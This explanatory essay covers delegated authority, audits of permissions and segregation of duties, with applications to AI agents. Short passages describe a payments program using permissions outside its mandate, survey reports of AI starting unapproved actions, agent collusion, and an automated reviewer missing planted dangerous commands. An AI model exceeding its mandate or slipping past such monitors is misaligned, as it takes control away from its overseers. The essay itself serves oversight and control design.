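A public body can't make an unlawful delegation lawful by approving the results. In Barnard v National Dock Labour Board (1953), a local board had let its port manager discipline dockers. The Court of Appeal held that the board had no power to delegate this and therefore couldn't ratify what the manager had done.

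An official can also keep the power but let someone else make the decision. In H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel under a policy of not allowing such digging while the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. Officials may take advice and usually follow it, but they must be willing to depart from it.

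Software can produce something that looks like a decision when no official has made one. In Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), an Australian tax officer used a computer template to produce a letter that appeared to cancel interest on a tax debt. A majority of the Full Federal Court held that there was no decision, because no official had considered the matter and reached that conclusion, so the taxpayer could not rely on the letter.

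### When a credit score is the decision

European data protection law can treat a program's output as the decision itself. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the EU Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

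The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refuse almost every consumer whose score is too low. The judges also worried that if only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank would generally be unable to. Such scoring is now unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with proper safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

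In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority over the loan, but SCHUFA had much of the real authority, and the court attached legal duties to real authority. The court didn't say how often a lender must depart from the score to escape the rule, but a bank that overruled one low score in five would have a better argument than one that almost never did.

Regulators have since enforced the rule. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, an Austrian energy supplier rejected a customer within about a minute because of a score from the agency KSV1870. In September 2025 the Austrian authority barred KSV1870 from scoring that customer for automated decisions without consent. The authority accepted that the supplier's own automated check was necessary for a contract, but reprimanded the supplier for explaining it poorly. The same month,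 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain automated rejections of credit card applications. PwC Legal reports that SCHUFA has introduced a simpler score and a free account where people can see it.

The SCHUFA rule could still change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects to a European Commission proposal that would stop Article 22 from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the change to the article's structure. The Council approved its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* notes that Parliament had yet to adopt its own. The rule stands until the two institutions agree.

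Article 22 protects people, not companies, so it wouldn't help most suppliers. A self-employed driver might have a claim if the payments program kept putting his invoices last, the manager always followed the program, and the delays hurt him enough to count as significant.

### Who answers for a chatbot or an AI agent

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt consulted the airline's chatbot after a grandmother's death and was told that customers could travel first and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the site correctly stated that this was not allowed. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part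 of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

The decision rests on *negligent misrepresentation*. Air Canada failed to take the reasonable care it owed Moffatt, a customer, who reasonably relied on the wrong information and lost money. The tribunal did not find that the chatbot was an agent or that it had made a contract. Hoyle, a barrister, suggested in a mailing-list exchange that apparent authority would also have supported the claim, since the airline had put the chatbot on its site to answer customers. The difference would matter to a company that had tested its chatbot carefully, because care is a defence to negligence but not to a promise made with apparent authority. *Moffatt* is also a weak precedent. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* describes it as apparently the only decision directly on the point, and notes that the tribunal accepted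 the duty of care without citing further legal authority.

Agency law fits software awkwardly because it governs relationships between persons. Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook that a computer program cannot be an agent, even when it acts as an intermediary. Programs can still make binding contracts for the people who use them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. In England, the Law Commission concluded in 2021 that existing principles can generally accommodate automated contracts, according to Browne Jacobson's *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*.

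The law is less clear when a program agrees to absurd terms. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's technology regulator, describes Quoine v B2C2 (2020), in which a technical fault led programs to trade cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To undo the trades, the losing side had to show that the other side knew of the mistake. The court considered what the other side's programmer knew when writing the program, and upheld the trades. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader would have seen the price as an error. Those programs followed fixed rules, but an AI agent may accept terms no programmer imagined, so it remains open whether the majority's test would apply to one.

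Most of the lawyers IMDA consulted thought that contract and negligence law could deal with many cases involving AI agents, perhaps with some adaptation. A company may still be liable when an agent behaves unexpectedly, because negligence law generally requires the type of harm, such as financial loss, to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it came about. But if everyone took proper care and the agent still caused harm, the victim may have nobody to sue.

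The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues non-binding statements on law and technology, reached a similar position in July 2026. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted its statement on unintended harm, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. A person may be liable for a chatbot's misleading output if they adopted it, authorised it or held it out as theirs, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. Otherwise, if nobody is at fault and the narrow rules on defective products don't apply, the conclusion, quoted by Freshfields, is that "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

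Replacing the clerk with a program could therefore leave a supplier worse off. An employer is liable for a clerk's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* explains that this rule can't apply to AI's own failures, because AI has no legal personality. The supplier would have to find a person who was careless in building, choosing or supervising the program.

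New statutes close part of this gap. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers defective AI systems that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates individuals for harm such as injury and does little for a business that has only lost money. In England, the Law Commission warned in a discussion paper (2025) that nobody may be liable for some harm caused by autonomous AI. It is now reviewing the rules on defective products, which, according to SCL, generally don't cover AI unless it is part of a physical product.

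### Keeping a practice from becoming authority

The company should decide whether it wants the practice to continue. If the assistant chooses suppliers well, the manager can give it written authority to do so, with limits such as no surcharges and no delay beyond three weeks. If she doesn't want the practice to continue, she has to object promptly and act consistently with that objection, because a written ban will have little effect if she keeps approving surcharges. Brayhead's board knew for months what its chairman was doing, and a clear objection would have greatly weakened the case against Brayhead.

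She also has to tell the suppliers. Under the American Law Institute's rules, the assistant's actual authority ends once the assistant has notice that she has revoked it, but apparent authority lasts as long as outsiders can reasonably believe the assistant still has actual authority. A short letter to everyone who has dealt with the assistant, naming the person who can agree to new terms, would usually be enough. The company should also send one when the clerk leaves, because closing the clerk's account does not notify the haulage firm.

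If the company discovers a deal it never authorised, it should reject the deal before taking any benefit from it. It can't safely use the extra three weeks and then refuse the surcharge.

A company whose program makes many small agreements can negotiate the right to cancel them within a set period. IMDA gives the example of a company whose agents buy goods all week while people review the purchases only afterwards, and whose contracts let it cancel any purchase within the week. This works only if someone reviews the purchases before the cancellation period ends.

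## How to find authority that no document records

A company can object to a practice only once it knows about it. No single record shows everything an agent can do without a mandate, so someone has to compare what the principal decided, what the systems permit, what the agent did, and what else it could bring about.

| Gap | Data to compare | What it shows in the payments job |
|---|---|---|
| In the mandate but not permitted | Duties and account settings | The assistant should call the bank, but the bank won't speak to the assistant |
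| Permitted but outside the mandate | Account settings and duties | The assistant can change suppliers' bank details |
| Used but outside the mandate | Activity logs and duties | The assistant makes some suppliers wait |
| Permitted but not used | Account settings and activity logs | Either surplus access or access for rare tasks |
| Within reach but not permitted | A map of accounts, logins, data flows and approvals | The "on hold" mark stops new orders |

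The mandate is usually the hardest of these to establish, because much of it was never written down. The manager can write it down now, but she should do so before she sees the list of permissions. If she starts from the list, she will probably think of a reason for most of what is on it.

### Why usage logs are not enough

Many companies begin with account settings and activity logs, because a computer can compare the two without interviews. They usually keep the permissions the agent has used recently and remove the rest.

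Suppose the payments program inherited the clerk's 40 permissions but needs only 12 of them for its mandate. Over 90 days it used 10 of the 40, including 2 outside its mandate. It changed suppliers' bank details when an invoice showed a new account number, and it opened confidential contracts to look up payment terms.

| | Used in 90 days | Not used |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the mandate | 8 | 4 |
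| Outside the mandate | 2 | 26 |

The rule would remove 30 permissions, 26 of them correctly. The other 4, such as the right to prepare the year-end supplier report, are part of the job. The rule would also keep the 2 permissions that nobody authorised, because the program uses them. It is right about 34 of the 40 permissions, but one of its mistakes leaves the program able to redirect a supplier's money. Applying the rule also makes the problem harder to see, because every remaining permission has recent activity to justify it.

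With a log covering 13 months, the rule would keep most of the permissions needed only once a year. But the log would also contain more unauthorised use, and the rule would keep the permissions used that way too.

Usage data alone therefore tends to confirm de facto authority, but it still helps to sort the work. The 26 permissions that are neither needed nor used can be removed with little discussion. The manager has to decide about the 2 that the program uses without a mandate, and she may well want it to read the contracts.

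### Why access reviews remove so little

Many regulations require companies to carry out *access reviews*, in which managers or system owners periodically confirm or withdraw each permission. A manager knows what the job involves and so can compare permissions with the mandate, but in practice reviewers withdraw very little. For *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (2024), Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues asked ten specialists how much access in medium-sized and large organisations is excessive, and the average estimate was 22.8%. They also cite a real case in which reviewers withdrew only 1.2%. The gap is very large, but it is only a rough guide to how much excessive access reviews miss, because the first figure is an opinion and the second comes from a single case.

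Scale is part of the reason. A large organisation may need hundreds of reviewers to go through more than 100,000 permissions, and one review may still be under way when the next is due. Reviewers often can't tell from a permission's name what it allows, and they tend to keep it when unsure. They also have other jobs. One specialist's company required a written note with each decision, and a reviewer filled every box with question marks. Another specialist described colleagues who filtered the reminder e-mails and never looked at them again.

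Approving everything is also the safer choice for the reviewer, for the same reason that administrators rarely remove access on their own initiative.

Better software makes reviews faster but has barely improved their accuracy. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov found in interviews that reviewers need to know about the user, the user's job and the history of the access rules. In *To authorize or not authorize* (2014), they compared AuthzMap, a screen designed around those needs, with two commercial systems in a study of 340 participants. Reviews with AuthzMap were faster in five of seven scenarios. They were more accurate in one scenario and less accurate in another.

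Baumer and colleagues tested the effect of preset answers. They gave 102 participants, mostly students, a page describing the teams in an invented marketing department and asked them to review 160 permissions, half of them excessive. One group started with every permission marked "accept", another with all of them marked "reject", and a third with none marked.

| Preset answer | Average time | Permissions kept | Share of those kept that were excessive |
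|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 57.8% | 21.0% |
| Accept | 19 minutes | 58.7% | 20.8% |
| Reject | 21 minutes | 51.8% | 22.9% |

Presetting the answer to "reject" made people remove more items, but not more of the items that should have been removed. Two participants, one in each preset group, left every preset answer unchanged.

All three groups did well. From the published averages, a typical participant removed about 60 of the 80 excessive permissions and only about 9 of the 80 legitimate ones. Real reviewers might do nearly as well if they also had a clear page describing what each team does. But the students had an easier task, because half of the permissions were excessive, which made them easy to find, and no colleague would complain about losing access.

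For the payments program, we would start by showing the manager the two permissions it uses outside its mandate, described by their effects. She can judge whether the program should be able to "change the account that a supplier's money goes to." She should also see when the program last used each permission, though learning that it used one yesterday could easily persuade her to approve it.

A mistake can also do harm for months before the next review. *Baaz* (Das, Bhagwan and Naldurg) describes a system that monitors changes to access settings and alerts administrators to likely errors. That helps with new mistakes, but an alert about one permission won't show everything the agent can reach through other permissions.

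### Mapping accounts and logins

Control over computers, like information passing between programs, can spread along paths that no list of permissions contains. Suppose a technician logs in to the assistant's computer to install a printer. The computer then holds a digital ticket that lets it act for the technician. An attacker who already controls that computer can use the ticket on every machine the technician administers, collect more tickets there, and use those to reach further machines. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) call this an *identity snowball attack* in *Heat-ray*.

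Their system, Heat-ray, draws a graph whose points are machines, accounts and groups of accounts. An arrow means that whoever controls the first point can control the second. There are four kinds of arrow:

- from a machine to an account that has logged in to it
- from an account to a group it belongs to
- from an account to a machine it administers
- from a group to a machine its members administer

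The first kind comes from records of use and the others from permissions, so both types of data are needed. A list of the technician's permissions, for example, would not show the visit to the assistant's computer.

The researchers collected 8.5 days of data from one large organisation in March 2007. The graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and about 4.5 million arrows. They picked 1,000 machines at random from those with at least one login. From 981 of them, an attacker could have gone on to control more than 1,000 other machines.

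That figure assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines. The researchers also tried assuming the opposite, that each ticket disappears immediately and no login happens again. Even then, an attacker starting from a typical machine could take over more than 700 others within a day.

To find the most useful changes, Heat-ray looks for a *sparse cut*, a small set of arrows whose removal separates many machines from one another. It tries to make this ratio as small as possible:

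$$\frac{\text{total cost of the arrows removed}}{\text{number of pairs of machines separated}}$$

For example, removing the only arrow from one group of 100 machines to another group of 100 separates 10,000 pairs. Removing the only arrow from a group of 199 machines to a single machine separates 199 pairs. If both changes take the same effort, the first is about 50 times as effective.

Heat-ray initially treats every arrow as equally disruptive to remove. It proposes changes, an administrator accepts or rejects them, and the system uses those answers to estimate which other changes would disrupt people's work. In the test, ten rounds took less than three hours in total and produced 9,000 proposals, of which 1,745 were acceptable. The number of dangerous starting points fell from 981 to 453 after the first round and to 41 after the tenth, a 96% reduction.

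Examining each account or group separately was much less effective. The researchers tried removing administrative rights from groups with many members and many machines, and restricting powerful accounts to one machine each. With both rules in place, more than 240 of 1,000 starting points were still dangerous. An account that looks unremarkable can matter a great deal because of its position in the graph.

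This is strong evidence that ordinary grants of access can add up to enormous reach, and that relatively few changes can remove most of it. But the evidence comes from one organisation and is almost twenty years old. The researchers judged the proposals themselves, using rules they had developed with the organisation's administrators, and measured the improvement on the graph. Some of those rules relied on past use. When the researchers removed a large group's administrative rights to a machine, they restored those rights to any account that had logged in to it, so someone who still used an old server without a mandate would have kept access.

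Heat-ray maps control over machines, so it would miss the "on hold" mark that stops a supplier's orders. To find that mark, a company has to add arrows for data that one program writes and another acts on. Parisel's graph of influence among AI agents does this for shared files and messages, and records which file or message channel justified each arrow.

### Finding out who acted

Activity logs usually identify an account, but a company may not know who or what was using it. If a clerk, a trained substitute and the payments program all use one login, a change to a supplier's bank details appears under the same name whoever made it. The company then can't tell which of them holds the unofficial authority or whose access to withdraw.

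Other evidence can sometimes show whether the program or the substitute made a change. A change at 3 a.m. probably came from the program, and one made from the substitute's computer probably came from the substitute. Heat-ray dealt with a similar problem by assuming that any account logging in to more than ten machines was running an automated script. That assumption may be good enough for finding risky scripts, but it would be a poor basis for accusing someone.

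Matching records from different systems adds uncertainty. In that study, the login records gave network addresses and the permission records gave machine names, so the researchers needed a third set of records to connect them. If a clock was wrong, they could match a login to the wrong machine. An attacker who controlled a machine could also make it report false settings, so the researchers took the login records from the central server that issued the tickets.

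AI agents make these problems more common because one agent may work for several people. According to Help Net Security, about a quarter of organisations in Illumio's survey had, in the past year, seen AI start an action nobody had approved. To investigate such an action, a company needs to know which agent acted, who gave it the task and what it had just read. Giving each person and program a separate account is the first step, but the company can't do that for actions already in the log.

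Logs also don't record what someone left undone. If the assistant makes a supplier wait by leaving its invoice out of the batch, there may be no entry. An auditor would have to list every invoice due each week, remove the ones the company paid, and check whether the same suppliers keep appearing among the rest.

### How a replacement found a hidden bank account

An agent who controls the records can keep other people from making these comparisons. Compulsory leave, job rotation or temporary cover can get around this by having someone else do the job for a while. A well-known example comes from Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 16,000 people, where Rita Crundwell handled all the finances as comptroller from 1983.

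The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Pleads Guilty to Federal Fraud Charge* (2012) describes how Crundwell, the city's comptroller, stole more than $53 million. In December 1990 she opened a bank account in the city's name that only she controlled. She moved city money into it through the city's other accounts and spent it on horses, houses and vehicles. She told officials that the budget was short because the state was late in paying the city. She also made 159 false state invoices to show the auditors, according to the department's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced*.

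Crundwell had a mandate to run the city's finances, but not to keep an account the mayor didn't know about. She hid it by collecting the city's mail herself. When she was away, she had a relative or colleague collect it and set her letters aside, including the statements for the secret account.

In 2011 Crundwell took 12 weeks of unpaid leave on top of her four weeks of paid holiday. The city clerk, Kathe Swanson, covered for her that October and needed bank statements for a monthly report. Crundwell usually told her which accounts to ask for, according to the University of New Mexico's *Dixon Fraud*, but this time Swanson was in a hurry and asked the bank for all of them. One statement was for an account she had never heard of. *Criminal Complaint* (Garry, 2012), by the FBI agent who investigated, lists three deposits that September, totalling $785,000, and 84 cheques. None of the withdrawals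 seemed related to the city.

Swanson found the account because she asked the bank, which was independent of Crundwell, for everything it held in the city's name. The auditors had examined documents that Crundwell gave them. Crundwell's absence alone did not expose her, because she had taken holidays before, and Shaw Local's *Dixon mayor, clerk endured 6 months of silence* (2012) reports that Swanson had prepared the same report several times without seeing the account.

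A company that wants to use leave as a check should therefore have the substitute do the whole job and get records directly from banks and suppliers. The person on leave should not choose the substitute's sources, approve anything remotely or have someone collect the post. A colleague who covers for two days and follows the absent person's instructions would probably find very little.

The losses also continued for months after the discovery. The mayor went to the FBI, and he and Swanson kept quiet so that Crundwell would not learn of the investigation. Garry found that she moved about $3.6 million into the account between September 2011 and March 2012. She was arrested in April 2012 and later sentenced to nearly 20 years in prison.

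### What fraud examiners report

For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asked its members about the largest workplace fraud each had recently investigated. The report covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, and half of the frauds lasted a year or more before anyone detected them. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the cases, internal audit 15% and management reviews 13%. Employees provided 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%, so it makes sense to give suppliers a way to report concerns to someone other than the assistant.

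These figures cover only fraud, so they leave out other uses of unofficial power, such as an honest clerk choosing which suppliers to pay. They are still among the best available evidence on how organisations find out what trusted people have been doing.

Only 27% of the organisations had job rotation or compulsory leave. Their losses were about half as large:

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
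|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job rotation or compulsory leave | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Monitoring and analysis of data | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |

The last row calls for caution, because writing a code of conduct is unlikely to halve the cost of fraud. More likely, organisations with a code also have better managers, better records and several other controls. All 18 controls in the study were associated with smaller losses, as we would expect if many of them were partly signs of a well-run organisation.

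Company size probably explains little of the difference in losses between organisations with and without job rotation or compulsory leave. These controls were in place at 32% of organisations with at least 100 employees, compared with 8% of smaller ones, but the median loss was $126,000 at the smallest organisations and between $100,000 and $123,000 at the others. The rank of the thief may matter more. Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for staff below manager level, and an owner is unlikely to be made to take leave.

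The way cases enter the study can also create a correlation. Suppose that three companies would discover frauds of $50,000, $130,000 and $400,000 whatever controls they had. If compulsory leave exposes frauds of $20,000 and $30,000 at two other companies that would otherwise never have noticed them, the median falls from $130,000 to $50,000, although leave hasn't reduced any of the losses. The study could also understate what controls achieve, because if a control prevents a fraud, the fraud never appears in the data.

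A company with many branches could test this properly by introducing compulsory leave at randomly chosen branches and comparing all the losses later found there with those found at the rest. Until someone does, we think the case for compulsory leave rests more on how it works than on these figures. It lets someone new see the records, shows whether the company can manage without the absent person, and is cheap.

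Warning signs in people's behaviour are weaker evidence. ACFE reports that 12% of the fraudsters had control issues or were unwilling to share their duties, and that cases involving a refusal to take holidays had a median loss of $250,000. But the study has no comparison group of honest employees, many of whom also dislike sharing their work. Crundwell took 16 weeks off in a year, so looking for employees who refuse holidays would not have identified her.

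### Signs of who really decides

Even a perfect map of permissions would not show that a manager signs whatever an assistant prepares. To find that out, a company has to look at how people make decisions.

A reviewer can first count how often the manager changes the assistant's proposed payment lists. If she has changed none of the last 104 weekly lists, her true rate of changing them is probably below about 3%. But the lists may be good. To find out, the finance director could draw up a separate list each week for ten weeks without seeing the assistant's. If the two lists differ in six weeks and the manager signs the assistant's version every time, the assistant's choices are determining who gets paid. She may still have good reasons for preferring those choices, so someone should ask her to explain a few before she looks at the assistant's notes.

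Another sign is whom people consult. The company can ask several suppliers and colleagues whom they would call to get an invoice paid early. If they all name the assistant, they have probably learned from experience that the assistant can arrange it. But they may just be naming the person who answers the phone, so it helps to ask what happened the last time they called.

An assistant's absence can show whether the assistant was making decisions or was only needed to get the work done. If the Friday payments stop, the company depends on the assistant to run them. If they go out on time but to different suppliers, the assistant had been choosing whom to pay. A substitute who works only from the written mandate will also get requests it doesn't cover, such as a call from purchasing asking for a supplier to go "on hold", and these are clues to what the assistant did that nobody had written down.

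With software, a company can run this kind of test without waiting for a holiday. It can disconnect a copy of the payments program from the bank, run it on last month's invoices, and change one setting at a time. Suppose switching from "oldest invoice first" to "largest invoice first" changes which suppliers get paid, and the manager would have signed either list. The company then needs to find out who chose the setting. That person may not have access to the payments system today.

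## How dividing duties limits any one agent

A company that discovers how much its payments assistant can do may be unable to take away all of that power, because someone has to prepare the payments. But it can divide the work so that the assistant cannot both do something wrong and hide it without help. Accountants call this *segregation of duties*. It works even if the company doesn't know in advance which clerk is dishonest or which program is faulty.

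### Four duties and six pairs

COSO is a joint initiative of five American accounting and finance associations. In its current internal control framework, from 2013, it advises companies to have different people record transactions, authorise and approve them, and handle the related asset. US federal agencies follow a similar standard, the Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), usually called the Green Book. It has applied since fiscal year 2026 and adds reviewing to the list of duties. Accountants often make reviewing more specific and call it *reconciling*, which means comparing two records of the same thing and following up any difference.

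In the payments job, the four duties are:

- authorising, or deciding that the company should pay a supplier
- holding the asset, or being able to make the bank send money
- recording, or entering invoices and payments in the accounts
- reconciling, or comparing the accounts with the bank statement

Suppose one person has two of these duties, and honest colleagues carry out the other two as a matter of routine.

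| Duties held together | Can do a wrong | Can hide it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorising and holding | yes | no | Approves and sends money to a friend, but the bank statement shows a payment with no invoice |
| Recording and reconciling | no | yes | Could cover up a colleague's theft, but can't get money out |
| Authorising and recording | yes | yes | Enters an invoice from an invented supplier and approves it |
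| Authorising and reconciling | yes | yes | Approves a payment with no invoice, then marks the difference as explained |
| Holding and recording | yes | yes | Sends money to a private account and records it as a payment to a regular supplier |
| Holding and reconciling | yes | yes | Sends money to a private account and reports that the statement matches the accounts |

Someone who authorises payments or holds the asset can use that duty to commit a wrong, and someone who records or reconciles can use theirs to hide it. Each of the four dangerous pairs combines a duty of the first kind with one of the second. A two-person office can therefore divide the work evenly and safely in only one way, with one person authorising payments and controlling the bank account and the other keeping the records and reconciling them. The first person could still take money, but the second would see that it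 was missing.

The table covers what people can do in practice, which may differ from their job descriptions. The payments assistant is officially responsible only for keeping records. But the manager approves whatever the assistant sends her, so the assistant in effect authorises payments too, and could get an invented supplier paid. The assistant also has a leftover right to change suppliers' bank details, which is part of the third duty because it determines where the money goes. An organisation chart would show a proper division of duties, even though one person holds most of the power that the division was meant to separate.

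In a COSO example much like that of the bank details, salespeople should not be able to change the price list or their own commission rates, so a company should refuse a salesperson who asks for that access. Checking requests this way takes little effort, but it works only if the person checking knows what the salesperson can already do.

Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 after one man, Nick Leeson, had held nearly all of these duties. He ran both the trading floor and the settlement office of its futures business in Singapore. He made unauthorised trades, put the losses in an account numbered 88888, and controlled the staff who recorded and reconciled his trades. That July, the Board of Banking Supervision, which investigated for the British government, reported losses of £827 million.

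In 1994 Barings' own auditors warned that Leeson could start a transaction and then have his staff settle and record it as he wished, and they recommended that he give up the settlement work. He was still in charge of it when the bank failed. Even without that division of duties, the London office could have discovered the losses by reconciling his requests for cash with its own records of clients' trades, but it kept sending the money without doing so.

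### Procedures that nobody can bypass

Dividing duties achieves little if people can edit the accounts directly. David Clark and David Wilson addressed this problem in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military systems at the time mainly protected secrets, whereas companies worried more about false records. Clark and Wilson's model combines separation of duties with *well-formed transactions*, changes that a user can make only through an approved procedure.

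In the payments job, the clerk and the program would each have access to the accounts database only through procedures such as "enter an invoice", which checks the supplier, updates every total that the invoice affects and adds an entry to a log whose entries nobody can alter. Someone has to certify beforehand that each procedure keeps valid records valid. Another procedure regularly tests whether the records agree with each other, for example whether the suppliers' balances add up to the total the company owes.

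The system stores a list of who may run which procedure on which data. The list must specify all three because a clerk may be trusted to enter invoices for stationery but not for building work. Whoever certifies the list checks that it assigns incompatible duties to different people. Under the model, people who certify a procedure also may not run it, since they could otherwise approve a procedure with a hidden fault and then exploit it.

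A computer can verify that an order, a delivery note and an invoice agree, but it usually can't check whether the goods arrived. Clark and Wilson addressed this by having different people carry out the steps, so that a false entry by one would conflict with what another had seen. The payments program has the same limitation. If its only evidence of a delivery is a note the assistant typed, rechecking the note adds no information about whether the goods arrived.

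The rule that people should not run what they have certified is also useful for AI. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends that people who can change an AI system's settings should not also approve or review its output. A technician who sets the payments program to prefer the largest invoices could not then approve the resulting lists. GAO similarly suggests having different people design, test and install a system, and separating those who process transactions from those who manage the database.

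However, certification works much better for a fixed procedure than for an AI agent. COSO describes generative AI as probabilistic and liable to change whenever its instructions, data or underlying model change. A payments program certified in March might behave differently in April even if the company hasn't changed its own code. We think it is more practical to certify the few procedures through which the agent can act, and to assume that the agent may request any of them at the wrong time.

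### Static and dynamic separation

A company can separate duties permanently or for each transaction. Under *static* separation, a clerk who may enter invoices may never approve any. Under *dynamic* separation, the clerk may do both, but not for the same invoice, so the system has to record who performed each step and stop the same person from performing the other step on that invoice.

Dynamic separation suits a small accounts team because two clerks can check each other's work and cover for each other, but they may come to approve each other's invoices as a favour. Static separation avoids this pairing and needs no history of who did what, but it can fail when someone's rights change. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (2007), in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, describe an employee, Bob, who orders goods, loses the right to order and then gains the right to approve payments.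 He can now approve payment for his own order, although he never held both rights at once. To prevent this, a company can clear all unfinished orders before it changes someone's rights, or keep a history for open orders.

Requiring a different person for every step is often excessive. Li and colleagues take an example from Clark and Wilson in which buying goods involves ordering them, recording the invoice, confirming delivery and authorising payment. A sensible policy might require at least three people across the four steps and forbid the person who placed the order from authorising the payment. The same person could then place the order and record the invoice, which saves a handover.

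### Why role exclusions can miss the policy

Most large systems use role-based access control, which gives permissions to *roles*, such as "invoice clerk" or "payment approver", and then assigns people to the roles. To separate duties, an administrator usually forbids anyone to hold both of two roles or, more generally, *t* or more roles from a list. Li and colleagues argue that people often mistake such an exclusion for the policy of separating duties itself.

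A separation-of-duties policy sets how many people are needed to complete a task, based on the permissions it requires. An exclusion only stops one person from holding certain named roles together, so it enforces the policy only while each role contains the expected permissions. Suppose a company makes "invoice clerk" and "payment approver" mutually exclusive. A year later, an administrator adds the right to approve payments to a third role, "holiday cover", so that approvals don't stop in August. A clerk with "holiday cover" can now enter an invoice and approve its payment, while the system still reports that the exclusion is in force.

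Exclusions can also require fewer people than the company intended. For example, a company may want three different people to enter an invoice, approve it and release the money, with a separate role for each step. If it only forbids one person from holding all three roles, two people can still complete the payment between them. To require three people, it has to forbid anyone from holding any two of the roles.

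Current terminology adds to the confusion. Li and colleagues explain that the American standard for role-based access control uses "dynamic separation of duty" for a rule that stops someone from using two roles in the same session. Under this rule, a person could still enter an invoice as a clerk, end the session, then start another as an approver and pay it. The rule limits how much power someone uses at one time, which helps prevent accidents, but it doesn't ensure that a second person takes part.

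A program can quickly check whether anyone breaks an exclusion by looking at each person's roles. Checking a policy that a task needs at least *k* people can be far harder, because the program has to establish that no group of *k* − 1 people has all the necessary permissions between them. For a two-person rule, it checks each employee once. For a six-person rule in a company of 1,000, it would have to consider about 8.25 trillion groups of five. A better program can skip most of these groups in a typical case, but Li and colleagues prove that the general problem is *coNP-complete*, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

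Verifying that a set of exclusions enforces a policy is just as hard, even in a basic version of the problem. The program must consider every way of assigning people to roles that the exclusions would allow, including assignments nobody has made yet. The check is usually easier in practice. Li and colleagues show how to translate it into a standard logic problem, which existing software can often solve quickly. They also give a method for generating exclusions from a policy. For some policies, no set of exclusions matches exactly, so the company has to accept a set that also forbids some harmless combinations.

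Most payment rules require only two people, so a company can test the policy directly. Every night, a program can add up each person's permissions from all their roles and report anyone who could both enter and approve an invoice. This would catch "holiday cover" the day after the change. It would still miss Bob's sequence of rights and an assistant who in effect approves payments through an inattentive manager.

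AI agents can also pool their permissions. Parisel defines collusion as something that a pair of agents can reveal, so Parisel's test for agents that influence each other only has to check every pair among connected agents, rather than search through large groups. This makes the test fast, but it can't enforce a policy that three separate parties must take part.

### What a second check is worth

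Two checks are often far less than twice as good as one. Suppose the company receives some faulty invoices, and each of two checkers misses 2% of them. Let *p* be that chance and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both always miss the same invoices. Then:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

| Correlation | Faulty invoices that both miss | Number out of 10,000 | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
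|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 4 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.43% | 43 | 22% |
| 1 | 2% | 200 | 100% |

If two experts each miss 2% of faulty invoices and their misses have a correlation of 0.2, nearly eleven times as many faulty invoices get past both as would if their misses were independent. Replacing the second expert with an independent checker who missed 20% would work slightly better. The company may therefore do better to have somebody from the warehouse confirm the delivery than to have a second accountant look at the same paperwork.

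A second check that rarely catches anything adds little protection, even if its mistakes are independent of the first's. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, the automated reviewer missed 116 of them, and the human testers refused 6 of those. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16, and about 100 would still have got through.

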